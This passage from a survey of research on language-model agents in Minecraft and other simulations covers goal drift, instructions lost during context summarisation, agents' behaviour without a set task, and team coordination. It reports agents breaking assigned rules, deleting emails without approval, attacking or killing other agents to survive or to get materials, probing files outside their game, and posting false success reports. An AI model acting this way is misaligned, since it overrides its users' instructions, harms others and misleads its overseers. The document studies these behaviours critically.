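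If several changes reduced the drift, the causes would probably be interacting, and the experimenter would have to test combinations. Another useful test would keep the ten-action window but give the agent a list of the slabs it had filled. If that stopped the drift, the problem was lost information about progress rather than the length of the history itself.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

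Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled study of the problem in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit, without directly ordering it to switch.

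The drift score compares the share of the available budget that an agent invested in line with its goal in two runs, one with this pressure and one without:

drift = share without pressure − share with pressure

An agent that invested 80 per cent of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure scored 0.2. Negative results counted as zero.

When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the competing goal significantly reduced drift in every model. The wording of Diamond Maximizer's prompt could plausibly have made a similar difference.

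In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never actively invested against its goal in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell some stocks it had bought during the profit phase. The agents generally drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

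Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, drift was much lower in nearly all cases, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of gibberish replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting that conclusion weren't statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never invested against its goal when continuing its own history, but it began to do so when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini.

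These results fit the part of Andrzejewski's hypothesis in which deviations spread through the history. They are less informative about how his agent's drift started, because nobody was pressuring it to build a castle. The drift score would not detect drift that happens without pressure, because it is the difference between a run with pressure and a run without it, and an agent that drifted equally far in both would score zero.

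### Whether newer models still drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under similar pressure, all the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift over 30 steps. Only the older GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to act on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, but after a long run that also included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps.

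Menon and colleagues also found that unclear instructions caused some apparent drift. GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently only after the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held. In a second simulation, agents had to put insured patients first in an emergency-room queue, despite pressure to favour the sickest. Most models that took over from a drifting agent in this simulation recovered, so whether a model inherits drift depends heavily on the task.

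The emergency-room test also shows that drift isn't always bad, since many people would want an agent to abandon that rule. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) examined whether models drift more readily towards some values than others. They gave coding agents a rule and a series of 12 tasks, and put arguments against the rule in the code comments. When GPT-5 mini was told to favour efficiency over security checks, it obeyed at first but had broken the rule by step nine in every run. It drifted little when the rule was to favour security and the comments contained arguments for efficiency. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either rule.

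The runs without persuasive comments are closer to the diamond experiment. In one, the rule was to write passwords directly into the code for convenience. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it increasingly often, even though the code contained no arguments against it. A model checking for deliberate violations found none, so Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may have failed to follow the rule. Some newer models therefore still gradually depart from their instructions without outside pressure, but these departures may be lapses rather than signs of new aims.

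Agents can also depart from their instructions because the scaffold dropped those instructions when it summarised the history, a step known as compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents three rules against cheating and found that the first summary omitted about one of them on average. By the tenth summary, about two were missing. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. However, some agents began to cheat before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

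*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case in which an agent did lose an instruction before violating it. A user asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. The agent complied until a summary of its context left out that condition. When the user then prompted it to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

Diamond Maximizer could not lose its instructions this way, because they stayed at the top of its prompt. A Mindcraft agent might, if a player typed "build a tower, but don't touch my house" into the chat and the scaffold later summarised the conversation. In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 37 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone but only 6 per cent of those about what to build. If the same holds in Minecraft, the agent is more likely to lose the instruction about the house than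 the one about the tower.

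## What agents do when no specific task is set

Diamond Maximizer had a goal it could drift from. Other researchers have given agents a vague goal, or none, to see what a language model does without a specific task. These agents still receive a lot of text before they start, and it often gives them more direction than "no task" suggests.

### Voyager and its automatic curriculum

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) described an agent that chose its own tasks in Minecraft. It relied mainly on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The agent used one call to the model to propose a task, another to write a program to carry it out, and a third to judge whether the program had succeeded.

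Voyager's tasks were proposed by a component that Wang and colleagues called the automatic curriculum. Its prompt listed the agent's inventory, equipment and position, the blocks and creatures nearby, and the tasks the agent had completed or failed. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, added background by generating questions about Minecraft and answering them. GPT-4 then reasoned about the agent's progress and named one next task in a fixed form, such as crafting a given number of some item. In a desert, for example, it could suggest collecting sand and cactus before looking for iron. The prompt left out health and hunger until the agent had completed 15 tasks, so any failure to eat before then was partly due to the prompt's design.

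GPT-4 then wrote a Mineflayer program for the task. The scaffold ran it and returned any errors, along with messages such as that the character needed two more planks. The judging call compared the character's state with the task and suggested corrections if the task wasn't done. After four failed attempts, the agent moved on to another task. When a program worked, the scaffold saved it in a skill library under a description of what it did. For each new task, the scaffold retrieved the five saved programs with the most relevant descriptions, which GPT-4 could use to build longer programs.

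In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. It made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 rounds, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that splits a goal into smaller ones. Voyager was the only agent to make a diamond tool, though in just one of three runs. Two other agents, ReAct and Reflexion, never made a wooden tool. Wang and colleagues explain that open-ended exploration is an abstract goal and hard to act on without a curriculum.

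Replacing GPT-4's curriculum in Voyager with a random one reduced the number of different items the agent found by 93 per cent, which would leave about four out of 63. Many of the random tasks were probably too hard to attempt so early. A curriculum written by people also did worse than GPT-4's, and removing the call that judged whether a task had succeeded reduced the number of items by 73 per cent. GPT-4 was clearly good at picking a useful next step. But the prompt had told it to aim for finding new things, and the experiment measured how many the agent found, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 had interests of its own.

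Voyager's prompt also set the agent's ultimate goal, which was to "discover as many diverse things as possible" and become the best Minecraft player in the world. Tasks had to be novel, and the agent was to look for rare resources and better tools. The prompt ruled out shelters, even at night, because the agent was supposed to keep exploring. It also ruled out placing, building, planting and trading, because the model call that judged success relied on text and couldn't check the results. An observer who hadn't read the prompt could mistake Voyager's constant exploring, and its lack of building and farming, for GPT-4's own preference. Voyager did build a house when a person provided feedback.

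Voyager therefore chose its own tasks but not its own aim. In the terms used here, nearly everything it did was a chosen means. It had some freedom in choosing, and occasionally proposed crafting items that didn't exist in the game at the time, such as a copper sword. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) argues that the goals an agent sets itself are always constrained by its software or its system prompt, even when the instruction is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

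### A week of games and spreadsheets

Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes seven agents in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which each agent had its own Linux computer and all of them shared a group chat. Their goal for the week was "Complete as many games as possible", and they could pick the games. They ran for three hours a day over five days and didn't win any games.

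GPT-5 chose Minesweeper within a minute and stuck with it all week, apparently without ever seeing the board properly. It also spent a day and a half of the five days making a scoresheet for the contest, which nobody had asked for, and trying to share it with the other agents. It probably made the scoresheet as a means to an end, since a contest needs some way to keep score, but the sheet contained little useful data and there were no wins to record.

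o3, an older OpenAI model, strayed much further. It spent almost the whole week on spreadsheets that had little to do with games. The organisers noticed on the first day and told it to follow the goal. It played one session of the number puzzle 2048, announced that it would continue, and went straight back to its spreadsheets. It was searching for an "environment matrix" that it believed it had worked on during a holiday before the contest. The file probably never existed.

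Binksmith found a likely source for this seemingly unprompted goal in o3's memory, which was full of to-do items about the matrix. o3 had added the new goal without deleting them, so its old notes conflicted with the organisers' instruction. The notes may not be the whole explanation, because o3 had strayed from an assigned task before. When the agents competed to run the most profitable online shop, o3 spent the first few days giving the others technical support, much of it made up, and didn't open a shop until the organisers reminded it.

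### Energy, death and a "survival instinct"

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents a prompt that explained the rules of a simulated world but set no goal and did not tell them to survive. The world was a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs compete for resources. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and stepping on an energy source gained 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could share energy, spend 150 units to produce offspring, or kill another agent and take what it had.

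When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced so much that their population grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects "intrinsic reproductive drives". But they had disabled sharing and attacking for this experiment, so the agents could do little except move, stay put, talk and reproduce. Agents choosing among those actions at random would also have reproduced, so inferring a drive requires a comparison with random agents.

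A test of scarcity produced the more alarming results. Two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources, so killing the other was the only way to gain energy. In a separate test, single agents were told to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or led through poison, and agents were warned in the prompt that they would "die soon" if they stepped on the poison.

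| Model | Attacked under scarcity | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed orders, safe path | Followed orders, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
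| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Some attackers were polite. One wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. Other pairs searched for energy together until both died.

Each figure probably comes from only six trials, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the standard deviations reported for sharing also fit that number. If so, agents followed the order to fetch the treasure in 45 of 48 trials when the path was safe and in 31 of 48 when it was poisoned.

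The second column shows what happened when Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six trials to one. If the sentence had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). They interpret the drop as a sign that GPT-4o had been fighting to survive and relaxed once nothing was at stake. But the sentence could also have led GPT-4o to treat the scenario as a more playful story, where killing is less fitting. Both explanations predict fewer attacks, so this result doesn't distinguish between them.

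A survival instinct should also show up in both experiments. GPT-4o's behaviour fits this, since it attacked under scarcity and usually avoided the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but went into the poison every time it was told to. GPT-4.1 mini never attacked anyone, yet it usually refused to cross the poison. A single drive that varies in strength between models doesn't explain this pattern.

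The prompt also steers the agents towards survival. The agents are told that they die when their energy runs out and that they can "attack and kill" others to get more. The form they fill in each turn has a line for naming an agent to attack. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour with milder wording, such as plain "attack", so the word "kill" was probably not responsible, but the energy reward and the line on the form were presumably still there. The poison warning is also ambiguous, because people who write that an area is lethal usually want readers to keep out. An agent that stopped at the edge may therefore have been trying to reconcile two instructions.

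Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to training text, in which people constantly reason about how to stay alive. This is plausible, and it makes "instinct" misleading. A model trained on thousands of stories about starving characters can continue one convincingly, even though a character's death on the grid does nothing to the model. A better test would keep the arithmetic but call energy a "counter" and death "leaving the grid". If the attacks then stopped, it would show that the agents had been responding to the story.

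What agents do also depends on the actions their designers allow. They can develop a written culture, for example, only if they have a way to write. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes another grid world with scarce energy, limited lifespans and reproduction, but its agents can also write texts that remain in the world after they die. One agent running on GPT-5.1 wrote, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." The study reports cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at government, and traces differences between runs to particular inventions. A separate language model, the "AI Anthropologist", interpreted the logs, so the label "governance" partly depends on its interpretation.

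### Free time without a world

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) studied agents that had neither a task nor a game world. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied only briefly. Their prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each time an agent finished a reply, the scaffold started it on a new cycle. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

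In seven runs the agents started a project. One o3 agent began by recalling what it knew about ant colonies, then invented an algorithm in which simulated ants leave scents that repel other ants. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program it could not run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. In four runs the agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its notes instead. In the remaining seven runs the agents philosophised about their own nature.

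GPT-5 and o3 each produced projects in all three runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy in all three. Grok 4 showed each pattern once. Szeider set the randomness of the models' output close to zero, so some similarity between runs is expected, but Grok 4 varied even at zero. The differences between models are therefore probably real, at least under this prompt.

The prompt may explain why so many agents studied themselves. It told them that they existed in cycles, that their final reply was a private note to themselves, and that they had to choose what to explore. With no world to explore, their own situation was the most obvious subject. The operator also encouraged at least one agent. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, he told it that the point was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human-written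 text and does not claim that the agents were self-aware.

None of the 18 agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, but they had few opportunities to do either in ten cycles with a notebook.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave agents free time on a small simulated island. The simulation was not Minecraft, but the set-up resembles a Mineflayer agent's. Claude Opus 4.7, running in the coding assistant Claude Code, received lists of objects and coordinates as text and typed commands to walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. The island had platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there alone.

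Agents with no specific task built towers, climbed, and laid out patterns on the ground. One agent spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes. Later it hung up a ring as a basketball hoop and bowled a rock at ten cubes. When it accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. Another agent celebrated a juggling record of 50 catches, then checked its data, realised that the cubes had never left its hands, and cancelled the record. Sometimes an agent rested, answering each automatic message with a single full stop.

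The agents also learned things that helped them in a later building task. Cloos and colleagues gave the task to the 13 experienced agents and to 13 newcomers. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, but only two of the newcomers did. The twelve cubes are only enough for two towers, but most of the experienced agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard creates more cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two.

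These notes can also make a gap in knowledge look like a preference. Agent 12 drew pictures on the ground, such as a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat, in 25 consecutive sessions. It may have drawn so much because it didn't know it could climb onto the platforms. It was the only agent that never noted how to jump onto them, and it never set foot on one. Its routine also reinforced itself, since it began each session by reading the list of shapes it had made and picking a new one.

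Two parts of the scaffold encouraged this activity. One was a personality file, which included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." An agent that explores and keeps changing activities is following those instructions. But the file didn't mention bowling or memorials, so those particular activities came from the model. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the file, but they shortened the system prompt at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the file's effect.

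Whenever an agent stopped, it also received a message to carry on with whatever it wanted to do. The scaffold restarted the agent and reset the island every hour. Cloos and colleagues introduced the restarts because agents in long sessions became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

In early runs, before the researchers sealed off the software, some agents also explored outside the game. They read the source code of their world, found other runs and began interacting with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. Nobody had asked them to do any of this, but they had been told to be curious, and that instruction applied to files as well as terrain.

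Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents can't simply have been replaying memorised examples, because the island was new and the agents learned facts about it that helped them later. Six agents found that a throw in mid-jump goes much higher, which the designers hadn't known. This is good evidence that the agents learned, but weaker evidence about why they chose these activities, since bowling, basketball and Christmas trees made of blocks are all familiar from human culture.

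### What recurs across the experiments

The experiments differ so much that their results can't be pooled. "No task" meant something different in each.

| Study | What the prompt asked for | What the agents could do | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Discover diverse things; no building | Write Minecraft programs | New items, tools, distance |
| Binksmith | Complete as many games as possible | Use a computer and a group chat | Games won, how each agent spent its time |
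| Masumori and Ikegami | Nothing, or fetch a treasure | Move, share, attack, reproduce | Attacks, sharing, obedience |
| Szeider | Whatever the agent wants | Write notes, message an operator | Type of activity |
| Cloos and colleagues | Be curious; continue with anything | Move objects, climb, write notes and programs | Activities, signs of play, later skill |

The results overlap most clearly for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, which spent their free time on projects in all six of Szeider's runs and made unwanted spreadsheets in the AI Village. The two experiments used different software and instructions, so the models themselves may well tend to create their own work. Both models are from 2025, and newer OpenAI models may behave differently.

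Claude models are harder to characterise. In one experiment, Opus 4.1 had only a notebook and philosophised; in another, Opus 4.7 had an island and built towers. The experiments differed in model, personality file and surroundings, any of which could explain the difference in behaviour. Capability also matters. In the island study, a language model scored ten-hour runs for signs of play, such as invented rules and make-believe, and Opus 4.7's total was about five times that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

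Most of the agents kept records and stayed active, but their scaffolds gave them somewhere to write and kept prompting them. A fair test of what agents do without a set task would therefore have to vary the prompting as well as the model, lift Voyager's ban on building, and switch off Mindcraft's reflexes.

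## Small teams with a shared task

Agents that share a task have to divide the work, hand things over and rely on what the others tell them. Even a precise task, such as making a bookshelf, leaves much of this unspecified, including who fetches the leather. The best-documented small teams in Minecraft have two to five members. Their behaviour ranges from recovering a dead teammate's belongings to attacking a teammate for materials.

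### AgentVerse: offers of help and a wrecked library

In *AgentVerse*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) had small teams of agents make items such as paper, paintings, books and bookshelves. Their scaffold took each team through repeated rounds of discussion, action and evaluation. In the discussion, the agents spoke in a fixed order until they agreed on who would do what. Another model call turned the conversation into one assignment per agent. A copy of Voyager, running on GPT-4, then tried to carry out each assignment by writing Mineflayer programs. Afterwards the scaffold reported what every agent was carrying and which steps had failed, and the next discussion began.

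Chen and colleagues describe volunteer, conformity and destructive behaviours. In volunteer behaviour, an agent gives up time or materials for the others. In one task, two agents, Alice and Bob, needed three sugar canes to make paper. Alice offered to collect them while Bob waited, but Bob suggested that they both go. When Alice had the canes and Bob had the crafting table, she offered to drop the canes on the ground for him to use. In a task for three agents, Alice and Bob finished early and offered to help Charlie, who still needed more leather.

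The set-up contributed a lot to these offers. The agents shared a task, and after every round the scaffold showed them who had fallen behind and had them plan again. Helping was the obvious next step for an agent with nothing left to do. The prompt may also have encouraged helping. Chen and colleagues don't print the Minecraft prompt, but their prompt for tool-using tasks, which had the same kind of discussion, calls for high efficiency and parallel work. If the Minecraft prompt had similar wording, Bob's objection to standing idle was specified behaviour.

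Conformity means giving in to the group. Charlie was supposed to gather leather with Alice and Bob, but he began crafting things the team didn't need. They criticised him in the next discussion, and he admitted his mistake and went back to gathering leather. The criticism worked much like the reminders that Diamond Maximizer received from its second model. But an agent that gives in easily will also give in to bad criticism. In the same paper's mathematics tests, agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes abandoned a correct answer because a teammate wrongly objected to it. This accounted for roughly 10 per cent of the errors. Chen and colleagues did not see this with GPT-4.

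Occasionally an agent harmed other agents or destroyed an entire village library to get materials instead of gathering them. Making the three books for a bookshelf takes nine sugar canes and three pieces of leather, so the team has to find a river bank and kill some cows. Breaking a bookshelf in a village library gives a player three books at once. Killing a teammate can also provide materials, because a teammate who dies drops everything it was carrying.

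The agents chose both acts as means to an end, and the ruined library was a side effect. Chen and colleagues say the agents were trying to be more efficient, but they don't show which stage produced the decision. If the discussion produced the assignment "get three books" and the Voyager program broke the nearest bookshelf, the team may never have considered looting a village. Claude Sonnet took apart somebody's house in a similar way, by requesting fifteen jungle logs. An attack on a teammate is harder to explain this way.

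It is also unclear how common these behaviours were, because Chen and colleagues give examples but no counts. They didn't repeat the tasks with a different prompt or without the evaluation reports, so it is unknown how much of the helpfulness came from the model itself. The examples do show that GPT-4 agents could behave both helpfully and harmfully while working on harmless crafting tasks.

### What communication costs a team

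White and colleagues both described behaviour and counted successes. Their benchmark, MineCollab, runs on Mindcraft and consists of cooking, crafting and construction tasks that no agent can finish alone. One agent may have the stone for a house while another has the wood. In a cooking variant called Hell's Kitchen, an agent may have to bake a cake while only its partner has the recipe.

Success in cooking and crafting tasks fell from as much as 90 per cent with two agents to less than 30 per cent with five, even though more agents can do more work in parallel. White and colleagues attribute the drop to the effort of coordination. Agents have to keep track of who has what, avoid making the same stew twice and take turns at the furnace.

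Some of the drop may occur simply because larger teams have more to do. In the examples that White and colleagues print, larger teams usually have more dishes to make, and a single missing dish fails the whole task. If each dish succeeded 95 per cent of the time independently, a team would complete two dishes in 90 per cent of attempts and five dishes in only 77 per cent. A large drop would still remain to be explained by coordination.

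Mindcraft allows an agent to converse with only one other agent at a time. Two agents form one pair, but five agents form ten, so news that Bob has the last sugar cane may have to pass through several conversations. Some of the difficulty of communicating therefore comes from the scaffold, and a chat that every agent could read might have reduced it.

White and colleagues also report that success fell by more than 15 per cent when agents had to explain a detailed plan to each other. They say this happened with every model, but their own results for cooking are less uniform. The percentages fit groups of 12, 12 and 6 tasks, which gives these counts:

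| Model | Both agents had the recipes | One agent lacked them | Each agent lacked its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
| Llama 3 8B, with extra training | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 6 |

GPT-4o did best when the agents had to exchange recipes, although one more failure in a group of six would have removed most of its advantage. In crafting, Llama 3.3 succeeded about equally often with a full plan (5 of 14) and a partial one (4 of 11). Having to explain a plan probably hurts most teams, but these samples are too small to estimate the effect for any one model.

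The failures matter here because they can look deliberate. White and colleagues found that agents often undid earlier work, especially when a longer task gave them more to remember. In one construction task, an agent laid a layer of stone and the others completely destroyed it, perhaps because they didn't know that the stone belonged there.

Generosity can be equally misleading. Two agents, Andy and Jill, were making a golden carrot, which takes gold nuggets. Andy gave his nuggets to Jill, who thanked him and returned three "so we both have some". Returning them worked against the task. Jill was following an instruction in the agents' opening message to share resources but had lost track of its purpose, though an observer might credit her with a sense of fairness.

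Other teams were polite but failed because an agent didn't send one necessary message. Jill had the coal for a campfire, but only Andy had seen the plan, and he never asked her for the coal. She concluded that they needed charcoal, and both went searching for things they didn't need. In a cake task, Andy kept asking Jill for sugar cane that Bob had collected, then searched the surrounding area for more when there was none left.

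These agents used models from 2024 on short tasks. The next team had a much newer model, a chat that reached every member, and more than a day to play.

### Four Gemini agents and one paragraph of instructions

In October 2026 Google DeepMind published a run by Faldor and colleagues in which four agents killed the Ender Dragon. The computer scientist Jeff Clune had earlier told readers of Scientific American that killing the dragon was an even bigger target for AI than finding diamonds. The agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, and played in a randomly generated survival world on Easy difficulty. Their characters were named janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame. No one gave them any input during the run.

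The dragon lives in a separate dimension called the End, and reaching it takes many steps. Players first need iron tools and an obsidian portal to the Nether, a dimension full of fire and lava. There they kill creatures called blazes for blaze powder, which they combine with pearls from other creatures, called Endermen, to make Eyes of Ender. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure with a portal to the End. In this run, opening the End portal took twelve eyes.

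The game instructions were one paragraph long. They set the goal of defeating the dragon, permitted any means "within the rules of survival mode", and left the agents to decide how to share the work. A brief note listed the other team members. The agents also received general instructions, which Google DeepMind uses in every environment, to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory, report honestly, and pursue the objective without exploiting flaws in the environment or its evaluation.

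The scaffold was otherwise the one these agents use for software work. Each agent had its own cloud machine with a code workspace, file editing and web search. The agents had instructions to save their current work and next steps before the scaffold summarised their history. This arrangement helps an agent resume its work, so it accounts for some of the team's persistence over 27 hours.

The agents had access to web search, so they could have looked up a strategy. Faldor and colleagues report that none of the agents' game programs made a network request or referred to a web source, and that nobody mentioned one in the chat. This makes outside help less likely, but the search tool was separate from the game programs, so a log of its use would be more direct evidence.

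### From the first roles to the End

Ten minutes after the first program ran, janesick proposed in the chat how to divide the work. Less than a minute later auratian replied with a different plan, and gyldenia answered "Copy that!" The team quickly settled into roles. gyldenia took charge of supplies such as food and flint, while bulicame mined for diamonds. janesick turned iron into tools, and auratian prepared the portal. After 1 hour and 42 minutes, janesick placed the last block of obsidian, and auratian lit the portal two seconds later.

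In the Nether the team split up again. janesick found a fortress with blazes, while the other three hunted Endermen from low bunkers. An Enderman teleports towards a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall and can't fit under a two-block ceiling. The agents could therefore fight from inside the bunkers. After five and a half hours they had 15 pearls in a shared chest.

Getting the blaze powder home took more than six hours. janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions, and a fireball from a Ghast, a large floating monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. auratian then posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause of the loss and a fix. The agents had instructions to record lessons so that nobody met the same obstacle twice. Writing rules was therefore specified behaviour, but the agents decided what the rules said.

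To find the stronghold, janesick threw two eyes of ender from different places and recorded each one's position every 50 milliseconds. Its program fitted a line to each flight and calculated where the lines crossed, 1.3 kilometres from the village where the team was based. The estimate was 43 metres from the portal room. Human players use the same method, usually reading the angles off the screen.

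The team nearly lost the eyes on the way. auratian drowned eight metres from bulicame while carrying all twelve, and the eyes dropped as items. janesick and auratian each sent bulicame the exact spot and the minute when the eyes would disappear. bulicame recovered all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. The portal was open by 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run.

The dragon took longer than everything before it. Between attempts, the agents read its internal state, including its current behaviour phase, and wrote rules for fighting it, such as never waiting on the arrival platform and approaching only while the dragon was perched. Sometimes the dragon got stuck. About seventeen and a half hours in, all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes of each other. They returned to their beds in the ordinary world, leaving the End empty, so the game unloaded the dimension and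 the dragon reset.

About 21 hours in, auratian pointed out that ten crystals on top of obsidian pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. It also worked out how to destroy them without a pickaxe, by stacking dirt beside a pillar, punching the crystal and digging back down by hand. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and forty minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed, at 27 hours and 14 minutes, when bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

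The agents had been fighting for more than seven hours by then. The delay is odd because guides to the fight explain the healing crystals early on, and the model had almost certainly been trained on many such guides. Evidently, training on a fact about Minecraft didn't guarantee that an agent would use it at the right moment.

### 605 deaths

The four characters died 605 times, or about once every eleven minutes each. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) gives the main causes:

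| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Ordinary monsters | 351 |
| The dragon | 69 |
| Drowning | 67 |
| Falling into the void | 57 |
| Lava | 47 |
| Anything else | 14 |

The last row gives the deaths not assigned to any other cause. If the other causes are right, killings by teammates, which Chen and colleagues saw, could account for at most 14 of the deaths. Faldor and colleagues report no such killings. The void deaths include at least the four deliberate jumps, so the total overstates how often the agents failed.

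The agents treated death as the minor setback it is in Minecraft, hurrying back for dropped items and using death as a way home when that was quicker. Dying that often would be alarming if they had valued their characters' lives for their own sake. Their behaviour also fits poorly with a general survival instinct, although their goal sometimes required dying, and Masumori and Ikegami's agents usually had no such goal.

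Damage to the village is harder to judge. The team set up its first base there and took lava from it, and the instructions allowed any means within the survival rules. Faldor and colleagues don't say what condition the village was in afterwards. The server saved the world every five minutes, so someone could compare the copies and count the blocks the agents removed from houses.

### False reports and their corrections

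The agents sometimes announced things that hadn't happened. auratian's program once reported a success in the chat, and two minutes later auratian withdrew it, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". In other words, the program had reached a line that posted the message without first checking whether the action had worked. An invented example shows how easily this happens:

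```js
await bot.pathfinder.goto(new goals.GoalNear(x, y, z, 1));
bot.chat('I have the blaze powder!');
```

The character walks to where the powder should be and announces that it has the powder, even if the item has vanished. The model wrote the announcement into the program before the character set off, so the message was a prediction. A more careful program would check the inventory before choosing a message.

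janesick's false report was stranger. It announced that it was coming back with twelve portions of blaze powder one second after it had burned to death. A line left over from a running program would explain this too, although Faldor and colleagues don't identify the cause. gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

Neither case requires an intention to deceive, and a false report can do harm without one. If bulicame had relied on the report that the powder was on its way, it might have stopped collecting more. The two examples don't show how many false reports the team missed. To find out, someone would have to compare all 229 messages with the server's records.

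### What the instructions asked for

Faldor and colleagues list specialisation, a shared memory, home-made tools, mutual help and corrections as emergent behaviours, but some of these were already in the agents' instructions.

| Behaviour | Relevant instruction | How much was specified |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on coordinates, dangers and software faults | Record lessons in shared memory | The notes, but not their contents |
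| Helper functions for other programs | Build and refine reusable tools | The tools, but not which ones |
| auratian withdrawing its false report | Verify results and be honest | Nearly all of it |
| gyldenia challenging janesick's report | Be honest about one's own actions | Little; checking teammates was a chosen means |
| Dividing the work | The players decide how to share it | The decision, but not the roles |
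| Shared chests | None | None; a chosen means |
| Recovering a dead teammate's items | None | None; a chosen means |
| Jumping into the void | Any means within the survival rules | Permission only; a chosen means |

The agents made heavy use of the notes and tools. Nineteen minutes in, gyldenia warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs across all four agents. Another helper, a counter that stopped leftover code from running after its program had timed out, appeared in 1,519 programs, more than half of the total. The agents had been told to build reusable tools, and these helpers became part of a small shared library that nobody had designed.

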